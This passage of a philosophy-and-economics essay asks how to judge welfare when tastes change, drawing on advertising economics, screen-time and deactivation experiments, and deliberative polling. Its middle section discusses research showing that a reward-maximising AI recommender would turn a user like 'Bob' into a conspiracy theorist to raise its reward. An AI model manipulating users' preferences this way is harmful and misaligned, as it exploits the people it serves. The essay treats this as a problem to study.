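Averaging also assumes that the scores share a scale, and they may not. Richard Arneson imagines a pill that replaces a man's old desires, including his attachment to his family, philosophy and mountain biking, with desires for things like watching television. The pill raises the total satisfaction of desires over his life. Arneson thinks that if a friend swallowed it by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. On Pettigrew's approach, we should be glad if the gain is large enough and the new desires have enough weight. Many people would be sad, a reaction that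 is hard to justify by adding up satisfaction. But Arneson's neutrality would imply that we have no reason, for the friend's own sake, to keep the pills out of his reach.

### Advertising judged by both sets of tastes

Economists met the problem in advertising. If an advertisement changes what people want, economists can't measure their gain or loss in the usual way, by comparing demand before and after. The two demand curves come from different utility functions, as Goddard explains in a discussion of *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) instead judged both situations by the tastes people had before the advertising, then judged both again by the tastes they had after it. They found that in a wide range of plausible circumstances the market produces too much advertising even by the later tastes, and even if the advertiser's profits count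 toward welfare.

Both standards can give the same answer. Suppose a company with no competitors sells 1,000 jars of coffee a month at £5 each, and each jar costs £3 to produce. It spends £100 on an advertisement that makes people keener on its coffee, so it raises the price to £5.10 and sells 1,020 jars. It earns an extra £100 on the first 1,000 jars and £42 on the other 20. After paying for the advertisement, it is £42 better off.

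But the £100 on the first 1,000 jars is only a transfer, since buyers would have bought those jars anyway and now pay 10p more for each. The advertisement's real benefit comes from the extra 20 jars. By the old tastes these are worth a little under £5 each, or about £40 in total once we subtract the cost of making them. By the new tastes they are worth a little over £5.10 each, which comes to about £42. Either way the advertisement cost £100, so society as a whole is about £60 worse off. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, gives the general approximation for small changes:

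Change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (original sales × rise in price)

In the example this is £42 − (1,000 × £0.10), or −£58. The two standards differ too little to matter when the change in advertising is small. At the level of advertising that maximises profit, cutting back slightly would cost the company almost nothing and lower the price buyers pay, so it would be an improvement by both sets of tastes.

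The result depends on the advertisement raising the price, and Bagwell calls the evidence for that assumption mixed. If people really enjoy the coffee more after the advertisement, they also enjoy the first 1,000 jars more, and Dixit and Norman's calculation doesn't count this gain. Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that people may value advertising itself, for instance because it gives a product social prestige. In a reply quoted in Alston, Chalfant and Piggott's *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1997), Dixit and Norman (1979) said that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or advertising merely shifts their preferences among goods. They suspected that some readers would choose the first view once they saw what followed from the second.

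The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy later defended the former view. They treat an advertisement as a good that goes with the product, much as butter goes with bread, so tastes never change and ordinary measures of welfare apply. On their assumptions, a monopolist whose advertising doesn't raise prices will advertise too little.

Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, accepted the later tastes as the standard but objected that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose Tom bought the coffee before the advertisement and Priya didn't, and the advertisement makes her value a jar at £8. When she buys one for £5.10, the gain by the later tastes is far larger than Dixit and Norman assume, because they treat the extra jars as worth barely more than their price. They assume that the existing buyers are the people who, by the later tastes, value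 coffee most.

Shapiro's objection weakens the claim that such advertising is always bad when judged by people's later tastes. It doesn't affect Dixit and Norman's method, which is useful in Ana's case because we don't have to choose between the two standards when they lead to the same verdict. Suppose that once she was hooked, the app began putting more advertisements between clips she would have watched anyway. That would make her worse off by both her January tastes and her July ones. It is harder to judge whether getting hooked was bad for her. The coffee calculation doesn't answer that because it leaves out whatever people gain or lose simply by wanting something new.

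### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues study the same conflict in AI systems that act over many steps. They start from a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy specifies the system's action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

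This model has only one reward function, so it assumes that what people want never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state". Her cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

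In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives each showing −100. After one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further showing +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state. We can count doing nothing as 0. If the system shows him videos three times in a row, the total depends on whether we use the scores he gives in his natural state or the ones he gives as a conspiracy theorist.

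| Which Bob scores the videos | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

In the first row, the system breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after the third. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises moment-by-moment reward will cause the change. This can happen without anyone intending it, because changing the person is one way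 to raise the total reward.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system:

| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, looking back | Ignores everyone she was before |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock her in and make her miserable later |
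| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each moment without the system | Can't aim for anything better than that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often leaves little to do |
| Myopic reward | Her immediate one, ignoring the future | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
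| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Enlightened preferences belong in the privileged row, where Carroll and colleagues also place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. They doubt that anyone could learn a person's "true reward function", if she has one, because the ideal states of mind in which she would report it don't seem attainable. They also show that even the correct ranking might not protect her. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and an assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. If that original ranking was Derek's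 enlightened one, then following his enlightened preferences would lead him into a life in which he no longer held them.

We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's case which Bob to believe. Most readers side with the Bob who hates conspiracy videos, but we could keep every number and replace the videos with violin practice. A beginner dreads his first session and then loves playing for as long as he keeps it up. Most people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples, and conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. Our different verdicts must come from what we think about violins and conspiracy theories, or about how people come to like each of them.

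### What every self would accept

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids taking sides. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ the person could reach, it does at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the policy's expected total reward when we score every step by R_θ. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be made better for one θ without becoming worse for another. ParetoUD allows the system to influence someone as long as none of her possible selves would rather it had done nothing. For instance, an assistant that teaches Ana to cook faster might please all of her possible selves.

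The drawback is that a single dissenting self can veto almost anything. Natural Bob gives the three showings −300, so the system must leave him alone, which seems right. But it must also leave the beginner alone, with his violin unplayed. If Charlie initially condemns every step of a successful therapy, the rule forbids the therapy too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many domains. They suggest that in such cases we should ask whether the system should be built at all.

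We could loosen the rule by counting only the reflective selves. In the original scores, the reflective Anas of January and July give the half-year with the feed 4 and 5, and no feed 8 and 6. Suppose they would give 9 and 7 to a gentler feed that stops after half an hour. Both would accept it, so the designer may build it, even if the unreflective Ana of July would find it tame. The loosened rule still permits nothing for Charlie if he would still have a low opinion of himself after reflection. Excluding the unreflective selves is also already a judgement about whose view matters.

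If a designer needs every self to approve the feed before launch, disagreement among the selves should stop the company from launching it. But if someone judging the feed afterwards needs every self to condemn it, the same disagreement protects the company from a finding of harm. This happens with the altered scores, where the January self finds a harm of 4 and the July self a benefit of 2. The company even benefits from changing people deeply enough to produce one dissenting self.

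One way to remove that advantage is to ask both reflective selves about the process before asking them about the result. July Ana's approval would block a finding of harm only if both selves, knowing exactly how the feed changed her, accepted the process. Otherwise the judge would go by January Ana's view. This handles therapy well, because people often agree to a process without being able to foresee or endorse its result. Charlie may have started therapy willingly while still believing that he deserved to be unhappy. January Ana agreed to watch cooking videos, but she probably would not have agreed to let the feed experiment on her tastes for months. If she would not have, the feed harmed her by 4, even if July Ana approves.

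The rule will sometimes be wrong. A boy whose parents force him to practise the violin may object to this at nine, even after reflecting as carefully as a nine-year-old can, and be grateful at thirty. Under the rule, the lessons harmed him if he would have preferred football at nine. Parents, schools and courts generally give more weight to the adult's opinion in such cases, partly because a child's values are still forming. But this leaves them without a safeguard against bad influences, since the resulting adult may be just as grateful.

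## Enlightened preferences compared with revealed and stated preferences

The company can infer Ana's revealed preferences from its log of every clip she has watched, and it could learn her stated preferences by asking her. Working out her enlightened preferences, or what she would want after full reflection, is much harder. It is worth doing only if enlightened preferences avoid errors that affect choices and answers, or if they are harder for a manipulator to shift.

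| | Revealed preferences | Stated preferences | Enlightened preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data an observer needs | Records of what she chose and what else was available | Her answers to questions | Evidence of what she would want once informed and after reflection |
| Errors that get in | False beliefs, lapses of self-control, pressure from other people | False beliefs, wording, embarrassment | A badly chosen procedure, instilled tastes that survive reflection |
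| How a manipulator can shift them | By changing what she does | By changing what she thinks or is willing to say | By changing her more deeply, or by controlling the information |
| Who interprets them | Whoever holds the log, often the company | Ana first, then whoever wrote the questions | Whoever runs the procedure |

### What choices show

Economists have good reasons to rely on choices. Anyone can observe them, and they don't depend on Ana's memory. They are also hard to fake. Ana can easily say that she prefers documentaries, but to make her log show it she would have to sit through them. A regulator who goes by what she does can't easily pass off his own taste as hers. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, defend the view that choices are the right guide to welfare simply because they are choices, whether or not any underlying preference explains them.

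The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we can infer much less about people's preferences from their choices than revealed preference theory assumes. In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), he discussed the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose neither confesses because both think it wrong to betray a partner. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would conclude that each man cares about the other's sentence, when each may care only about his own.

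In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, so his choice would not have shown which apple he wanted to eat.

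Ana's log has the same defect. It shows two hours of clips a night, but she could be watching because she enjoys them, because she thinks citizens ought to follow politics, because her colleagues discuss the clips at lunch, or because she can't stop. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of revealed preferences in general. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure.

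An influence that changes what people want also changes what they choose, so we can't tell from the log of their choices whether the change was good for them. More data from July wouldn't help, because it would only let us measure more exactly what the feed had produced.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Choices can also conflict within a single day. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

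The researchers let a randomly selected group set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits.

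In a separate treatment, also randomized, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. People cut their use by 56 minutes a day. This weakened the habit, so they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model and estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31 per cent, if they had no self-control problems. This is larger than the 22-minute reduction from the limits, because overuse today strengthens the habit that leads to overuse tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal screen time, and suspect that the limits would have had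 less effect without this help.

Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. It also warns against concluding that the apps harm people overall, since someone can use a product more than she would like and still benefit greatly from it.

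Choosing to limit scrolling reveals a preference, just as scrolling does. If a person decides at breakfast to limit herself to forty minutes, but after dinner would scroll for ninety, she has revealed two conflicting preferences, and we can't tell from her behaviour which to respect. Most people would respect the limit, but they would be relying on a view about self-control that they didn't get from her behaviour.

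This method would also miss much of what may have happened to Ana. If she were an average participant, self-control problems would account for about 37 of her 120 minutes. But in July she is happy with her evenings and might set no limit. The limits measure how far people fall short of their own plans, so they can't detect an influence that changes the plans as well as the behavior.

### Paying for a platform to disappear

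Someone with perfect self-control can still use a product that she wishes didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that they might later receive a random offer to leave the platform, but only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it.

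Each student considered three situations. In the first, only she would leave the platform. In the second, the researchers would already have asked the other participating students at her university to leave in return for money. In the third, all participating students, including her, would leave together. The researchers said they would carry out the large-scale version if they could recruit two thirds of the university's students. These are the average answers from people who used the platforms.

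| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want $55 to do it | Want $47 to do it |
| The student, after others have received an offer to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 for it | Would pay $6 for it |

In the last situation, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to get rid of the platform.

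The answers are consistent if being left out is bad enough. Let u(1, X) be the value to a student of using TikTok when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it while they do. A campus without TikTok counts as zero. The usual measure of what a product is worth to its user compares using it with leaving alone, while the third situation compares using it with its absence. For the average TikTok user:

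u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55

u(1, X) − 0 = −24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives u(0, X) = −79. TikTok leaves her $24 worse off than she would be if nobody had it, but quitting while others keep using it would make her another $55 worse off, so she stays.

A general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the result. When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the experiment with map apps, the average value of the apps stayed positive even when everyone would lose them. Their policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that among users who wished the platform gone, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The prices may not hold for students in general, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take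 part in the deactivation study.

The value of the alternatives also depends on what other people do. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban took everyone off TikTok at once than if they were the only ones to leave.

Usage logs can't show whether an ordinary user would remove an app from everyone's phone, because she never gets that choice. If Ana's friends share clips on the app all day, her continued use shows at most that she prefers staying to being the only one who leaves. Her enlightened preferences might also favor staying, given what her friends do, but still rank a city without the app higher. Compared with that baseline, the app could then have harmed her without changing what she wants.

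### What people say they want

In a questionnaire, researchers can ask about options that nobody sells. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked their students whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said yes, compared with the 46 per cent who would pay for a shared break. Among TikTok users, only 33 per cent said yes, although 60 per cent would pay. The two measures were strongly correlated across students, but they imply different majority preferences about TikTok. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since four weeks without an app on campus differs from a world without it.

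Small changes in how a question is framed can affect people's choices as well as their answers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They offered other students a choice between a mug and various sums of money. The mugs and money were real, and both groups could go home with either, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for those selling and $3.12 for those choosing. For the same reason, Ana might refuse to give up her clips for cooking videos and, on another day, refuse to give up cooking videos for clips.

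The order of questions can have a similar effect. People judge their lives partly by whatever they are thinking about, so Ana will probably judge the app more harshly if a survey begins with her sleep than if it begins with the election. A question can even create the preference it is supposed to measure. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in it, and then realises that she wants to paint. Her new wish is real, but it would be misleading to say that the question merely uncovered it.

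People also change their answers to look respectable. More people tell pollsters they voted than official counts record, and Ana may tell an interviewer that she would like to watch less because that answer sounds sensible. She may be more honest on an anonymous form.

Anonymity doesn't help when the influence has made Ana sincerely approve. If the feed has led her to value her evenings of anger, a better survey will only measure that preference more accurately.

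The enlightened-preference standard also asks whether a person's approval would survive learning what she doesn't yet know. A manipulator can interfere with this test too, without changing her tastes, by distorting the available information. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and publicity that made the dangers of smoking look uncertain. A smoker who read everything publicly available in those years might have kept smoking without misgivings. Definitions that rely on public information, like Tarsney's, are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Railton's definition avoids it by appealing to an all-knowing advisor, but nobody can consult such an advisor in practice.

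### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the standard while admitting that choices conflict. They separate a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day, which option is the default, or the order on the screen. By their rule, one option counts as better for her than another if she never, under any conditions, chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them reverses when the conditions change, the rule doesn't rank them.

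Suppose Ana can choose cooking videos, half an hour of clips, or two hours of clips, and she always picks the available option she ranks highest at the time.

| When she chooses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At breakfast, for that evening | Half an hour of clips | Cooking videos | Two hours of clips |
| After dinner, phone in hand | Two hours of clips | Half an hour of clips | Cooking videos |

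She never picks cooking videos when half an hour of clips is on offer, so by this rule half an hour of clips is better for her. She makes opposite choices at breakfast and dinner between two hours of clips and each of the other options, so the rule doesn't rank those pairs. If she would have watched cooking videos without the feed, we can't use the rule to judge whether the feed harmed her.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking is never circular, and that no other rule of this kind can rank more pairs without overruling some choice the person made. These are advantages over picking whichever choice suits the judge. To rank more pairs, they let an analyst first exclude some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated.

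If we ignore the choices Ana makes after dinner, she prefers cooking videos to two hours of clips, and the feed harmed her. If we ignore her choices at breakfast instead, we reach the opposite conclusion. One could argue for ignoring the evening choices because temptation distorts what she chooses with the phone in her hand, or for ignoring the breakfast choices because she thinks too abstractly then and forgets how much fun the clips are. Bernheim and Rangel describe both arguments and accept that patterns of choice can't settle which is right. According to Edelman and colleagues, economists who decide which conditions to ignore rely on outside judgements about what a good human life involves, and so do philosophers who decide what counts as full information.

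Slow changes of taste are also a problem. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person gets, not as a condition of choice, because a meal is worth more to a hungry person. Ana's new taste could be classified in the same way. Two hours of clips would then be a different option for someone who loves them than for someone who doesn't, and we would judge how good her July evenings are by her July choices alone. If we treat the taste as a condition of choice instead, her choices reverse between January and July, and the rule doesn't rank the options. Neither classification shows that Ana was harmed. An analyst could reach that conclusion by setting aside all the July choices as products of manipulation, but he would have to identify the manipulation by some other means.

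### Preferences as evidence

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson took a different middle position in "Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics" (2009). They argued that preferences are evidence of welfare, but that satisfying them is not what makes a person's life go well. They thought preferences are good evidence when the person is choosing with her own benefit in mind, knows the relevant facts and judges them competently. Sen's prisoners don't meet the first condition, because they keep quiet on principle. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman's later list of flaws that make preferences a poor guide, including inertia, inattention, conformity and addiction.

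On this view, we can ask how strongly Ana's contentment indicates that her new pastime is good for her. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the pastime is good or bad for her, and that people end up content with 90 per cent of the pastimes that are good for them and 30 per cent of those that are bad for them. If Ana had taken up the clips in an ordinary way, her contentment would raise the probability that they are good for her to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. But if the feed keeps adjusting itself until 90 per cent of viewers are content, whether or not the clips are good for them, the probability stays at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 per cent, so her contentment is no evidence either way.

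These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why an outside influence can discredit even a sincere preference, without requiring us to decide whether January Ana or July Ana has more authority. The same reasoning applies to her reflection. If she would still endorse the clips after two weeks with the fact-checks, we should ask whether she would endorse them even if they were bad for her. She might, if the feed had instilled the taste thoroughly enough.

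But discrediting a preference doesn't show that the clips harmed her. A judge who gives it no weight needs other evidence, such as her sleep, friendships and mood, and some idea of why those things matter. Hausman and McPherson thought that economists could rely on everyday knowledge of what is good for people, without a complete theory of welfare. That is plausible for lost sleep, but less so for whether an evening of justified political anger is better than an evening of learning to make bread.

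### The rational person inside

Infante and colleagues object to the whole project of correcting preferences. Economists call this preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if her reasoning had been free of mistakes. They argue that it presupposes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that keeps it from getting what it wants. Behavioural economists have studied the shell in detail, but they don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

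"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. The cake's position might still affect SuperReasoner's choice, because none of these advantages determines how much he wants cake, and seeing it first might make it more appealing. If so, Joe's choice wasn't a mistake in reasoning, and there is no underlying preference unaffected by the cake's position for an economist to recover.

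The objection doesn't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people who choose a more expensive tariff for the same electricity have made a mistake, because practically everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. We have no comparable basis for saying which choice is the mistake in the cases of cake and coffee mugs.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. With procedural rationality, it is easy to picture someone inside her doing the reasoning. An economist can hold Ana's preferences to the structural standard without supposing that a more consistent Ana already exists within her, much as an editor can correct a sentence's grammar without supposing that its author had a perfect version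 in mind. This seems a good answer to the objection that purification assumes an inner agent. It doesn't tell us which correction to make, however, because Ana could remove a conflict between wanting sleep and wanting clips by giving up either one.

Hausman's position is less exposed to this criticism, since he doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even well-informed and rational ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to his comments, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Someone who treats enlightened preferences as evidence can say the same. She is predicting what Ana would want in certain conditions, which needn't be a fact about anything already inside Ana.

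If that prediction changes with irrelevant details, as SuperReasoner's choice of lunch might, it is weak evidence, but it may still be good enough to compare two outcomes. Suppose a student would want $7 to sell a mug but would value it at $3 if she were choosing between the mug and cash. There may be no fact about which figure is her true valuation, but a shop that talks her into paying $10 leaves her worse off by both. If the shop charges her $5, she is worse off by the $3 figure and better off by the $7 figure. We then can't show from her preferences alone that the shop harmed her, even if it chose its sales pitch to make her think of the mug as already hers.

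## How enlightened preferences can be estimated

To estimate what Ana would want after full reflection, researchers could study better-informed people who resemble her, inform Ana and ask her again, or train a machine to predict her answer. They have tried versions of all three, mostly on voters and social media users. None of these methods reproduces ideal conditions, so the results depend heavily on what researchers assume about the conditions they can't reproduce.

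### Simulating informed voters

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted if they had been fully informed. He used surveys from the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, which recorded each respondent's vote, social background, and political knowledge as rated by the interviewer.

Bartels used a probit model, which converts a score into a probability. In simplified form:

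P(Democratic vote) = Φ[I × S₁ + (1 − I) × S₀]

I measures how informed the voter is, from 0 to 1. S₁ and S₀ are the scores of a fully informed and a completely uninformed person with her background. The function Φ turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, and higher scores into higher probabilities.

Suppose that for women of Ana's age, income and religion, S₁ is 0.5 and S₀ is 0. A woman whose information level is 0.4 then scores 0.2, which gives her a 58 per cent chance of voting Democratic. To simulate full information, we set I to 1 and keep her background the same. Her score rises to 0.5, and her chance of voting Democratic rises to 69 per cent. Doing this for every voter in the survey gives an estimate of the informed election result.

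Bartels found that voters' actual probabilities of voting for a given candidate differed from their fully informed ones by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. These results fell short of other scholars' hopes that uninformed people could use cues such as endorsements to vote as if informed, or that their mistakes would cancel out in a large electorate.

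Althaus (1998) applied the same idea to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 surveys in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*. He found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because people know little about politics on average and some groups know much less than others. Suppose half of a city's residents rent and half own their homes. If everyone understood a proposed limit on rents, 80 per cent of renters and 20 per cent of owners would support it, or 50 per cent overall. But if all the owners understand it and only half the renters do, with the other renters split evenly, support is 65 per cent among renters and 42.5 per cent overall. A survey would report that lower overall figure even if everyone answered honestly and the sample was perfectly representative.

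In *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of his 2003 book, Althaus connects this work to an old dispute about how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx and Burke thought that political interests were objective, so an observer could identify them regardless of what people said they wanted. The simulation relies on what informed renters say, so no one has to decide what is good for renters.

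The simulation requires us to assume that uninformed people, once informed, would agree with informed people of the same background. But people who follow politics may also be more argumentative, more trusting or keener on equality than others of that background. Suppose 70 per cent of informed nurses support a tax and 50 per cent of uninformed nurses do. If learning about the tax would raise the uninformed nurses' support only to 55 per cent, the simulation overstates the effect of information by 15 points.

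Adding more background variables helps only if the surveys measured the right ones. Changing voters' values in such a model, for example how much they care about equality, can move their predicted votes about as far as changing their knowledge. Even if including knowledge makes a model fit the data better, that proves little. In surveys from the five presidential elections between 1992 and 2008, using the number of adults in a household in place of knowledge significantly improved the fit in three, though living with more adults presumably doesn't make anyone more enlightened.

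We could use the method on Ana's app by comparing viewers who know how it ranks clips with similar viewers who don't. Those who know might be unusually sceptical, or they might have learned about the app because they love it. We would also learn only what people like Ana tend to want. And if the feed had changed the tastes of both groups, setting I to 1 would leave that change in place.

### Informing people and asking again

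Deliberative polling avoids the comparison between informed and uninformed people by informing a random sample. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received briefing papers, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts.

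Before and after the weekend, participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but received no papers and joined no organised discussions. We estimate the weekend's effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. For example, if Republicans at the event moved from 3.0 to 5.0 on a proposal while Republicans in the control group moved from 3.0 to 3.4, the estimated effect would be 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 points.

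Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15 per cent of each party held positions at opposite extremes of the scale. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer together on 22 of these proposals, 19 of them significantly.

In earlier polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a problem for Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, which require only that someone has seen the information. A folder of fact-checks might have no effect on Ana, and we could mistake her lack of interest for a considered preference. She would find the folder harder to ignore if she had to discuss the clips with strangers.

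Discussion also brings social pressure. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, ask whether it pulls people away from their "full-consideration attitudes". This is their term for something very close to what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge called enlightened preferences. If A is a person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, and A* is her full-consideration attitude, they define how appropriate her attitude is as:

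Appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

Someone who rates a policy 0.3 but would rate it 0.7 on full consideration has an attitude with an appropriateness of 0.6. Nobody can calculate this for a real person, because the fully considered attitude, A*, is never known. Luskin and colleagues therefore look for warning signs in groups. They check whether members converge on one opinion, whether the group moves towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moves towards the opinions of its male, richer or better-educated members.

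Researchers found no strong or regular pattern of this kind across 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 combinations of group and issue. Opinions within groups converged slightly, but groups tended to moderate a little and to move slightly away from the views of their advantaged members. This makes conformity a less likely explanation for the results, but it can't show that people moved closer to A*, since a briefing paper with a subtle bias could mislead every group in the same direction without producing any of these signs. In America in One Room, too, moving towards the other party isn't necessarily moving towards the truth.

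The changes in opinion also seem to have faded. According to PolicyEd, an educational site that presents the experiment to students, people "ultimately went back to their old views". The effects on behaviour lasted longer. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants' voting differed significantly from the control group's about a year later, which they attribute to increased political engagement.

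The fading may mean that participants reached better opinions in Dallas and then lost them among partisan news and like-minded friends. It may also mean that a friendly weekend with strangers made them temporarily agreeable. Researchers could test these explanations by bringing the same people back in new groups with new moderators. If participants reached roughly the same opinions each time, those opinions would look like stable, considered judgements that fade in ordinary life. If they reached different opinions, it would be hard to treat either set as authoritative.

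### Four weeks without Facebook

People learn much more about life without an app by trying it than by reading about it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers randomly chose some of the people who would accept roughly that amount or less, and paid them to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

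Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small increase. If we picked at random one person who had deactivated Facebook and one who had not, the first would report higher well-being about 52 or 53 times in 100.

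After the four weeks, these people asked for up to 14 per cent less to stay off for another four, and they went on using Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, in which case the lower price reflects better information and is closer to their enlightened preferences. But their habit may also have weakened, leaving them wanting Facebook less, much as someone wants fewer cigarettes after a month without any. The lower price would then come from a change in the people themselves and, as with the conflicting choices that Bernheim and Rangel studied, we can't tell from the prices alone which to trust.

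The fall in news knowledge is a further complication. By the end, these people knew more about life without Facebook and could better judge how to spend their evenings, but knowing less about current affairs perhaps made them worse judges of an election. A month without the clips would be a good test of whether Ana misses them, but she would still need to learn how accurate they were.

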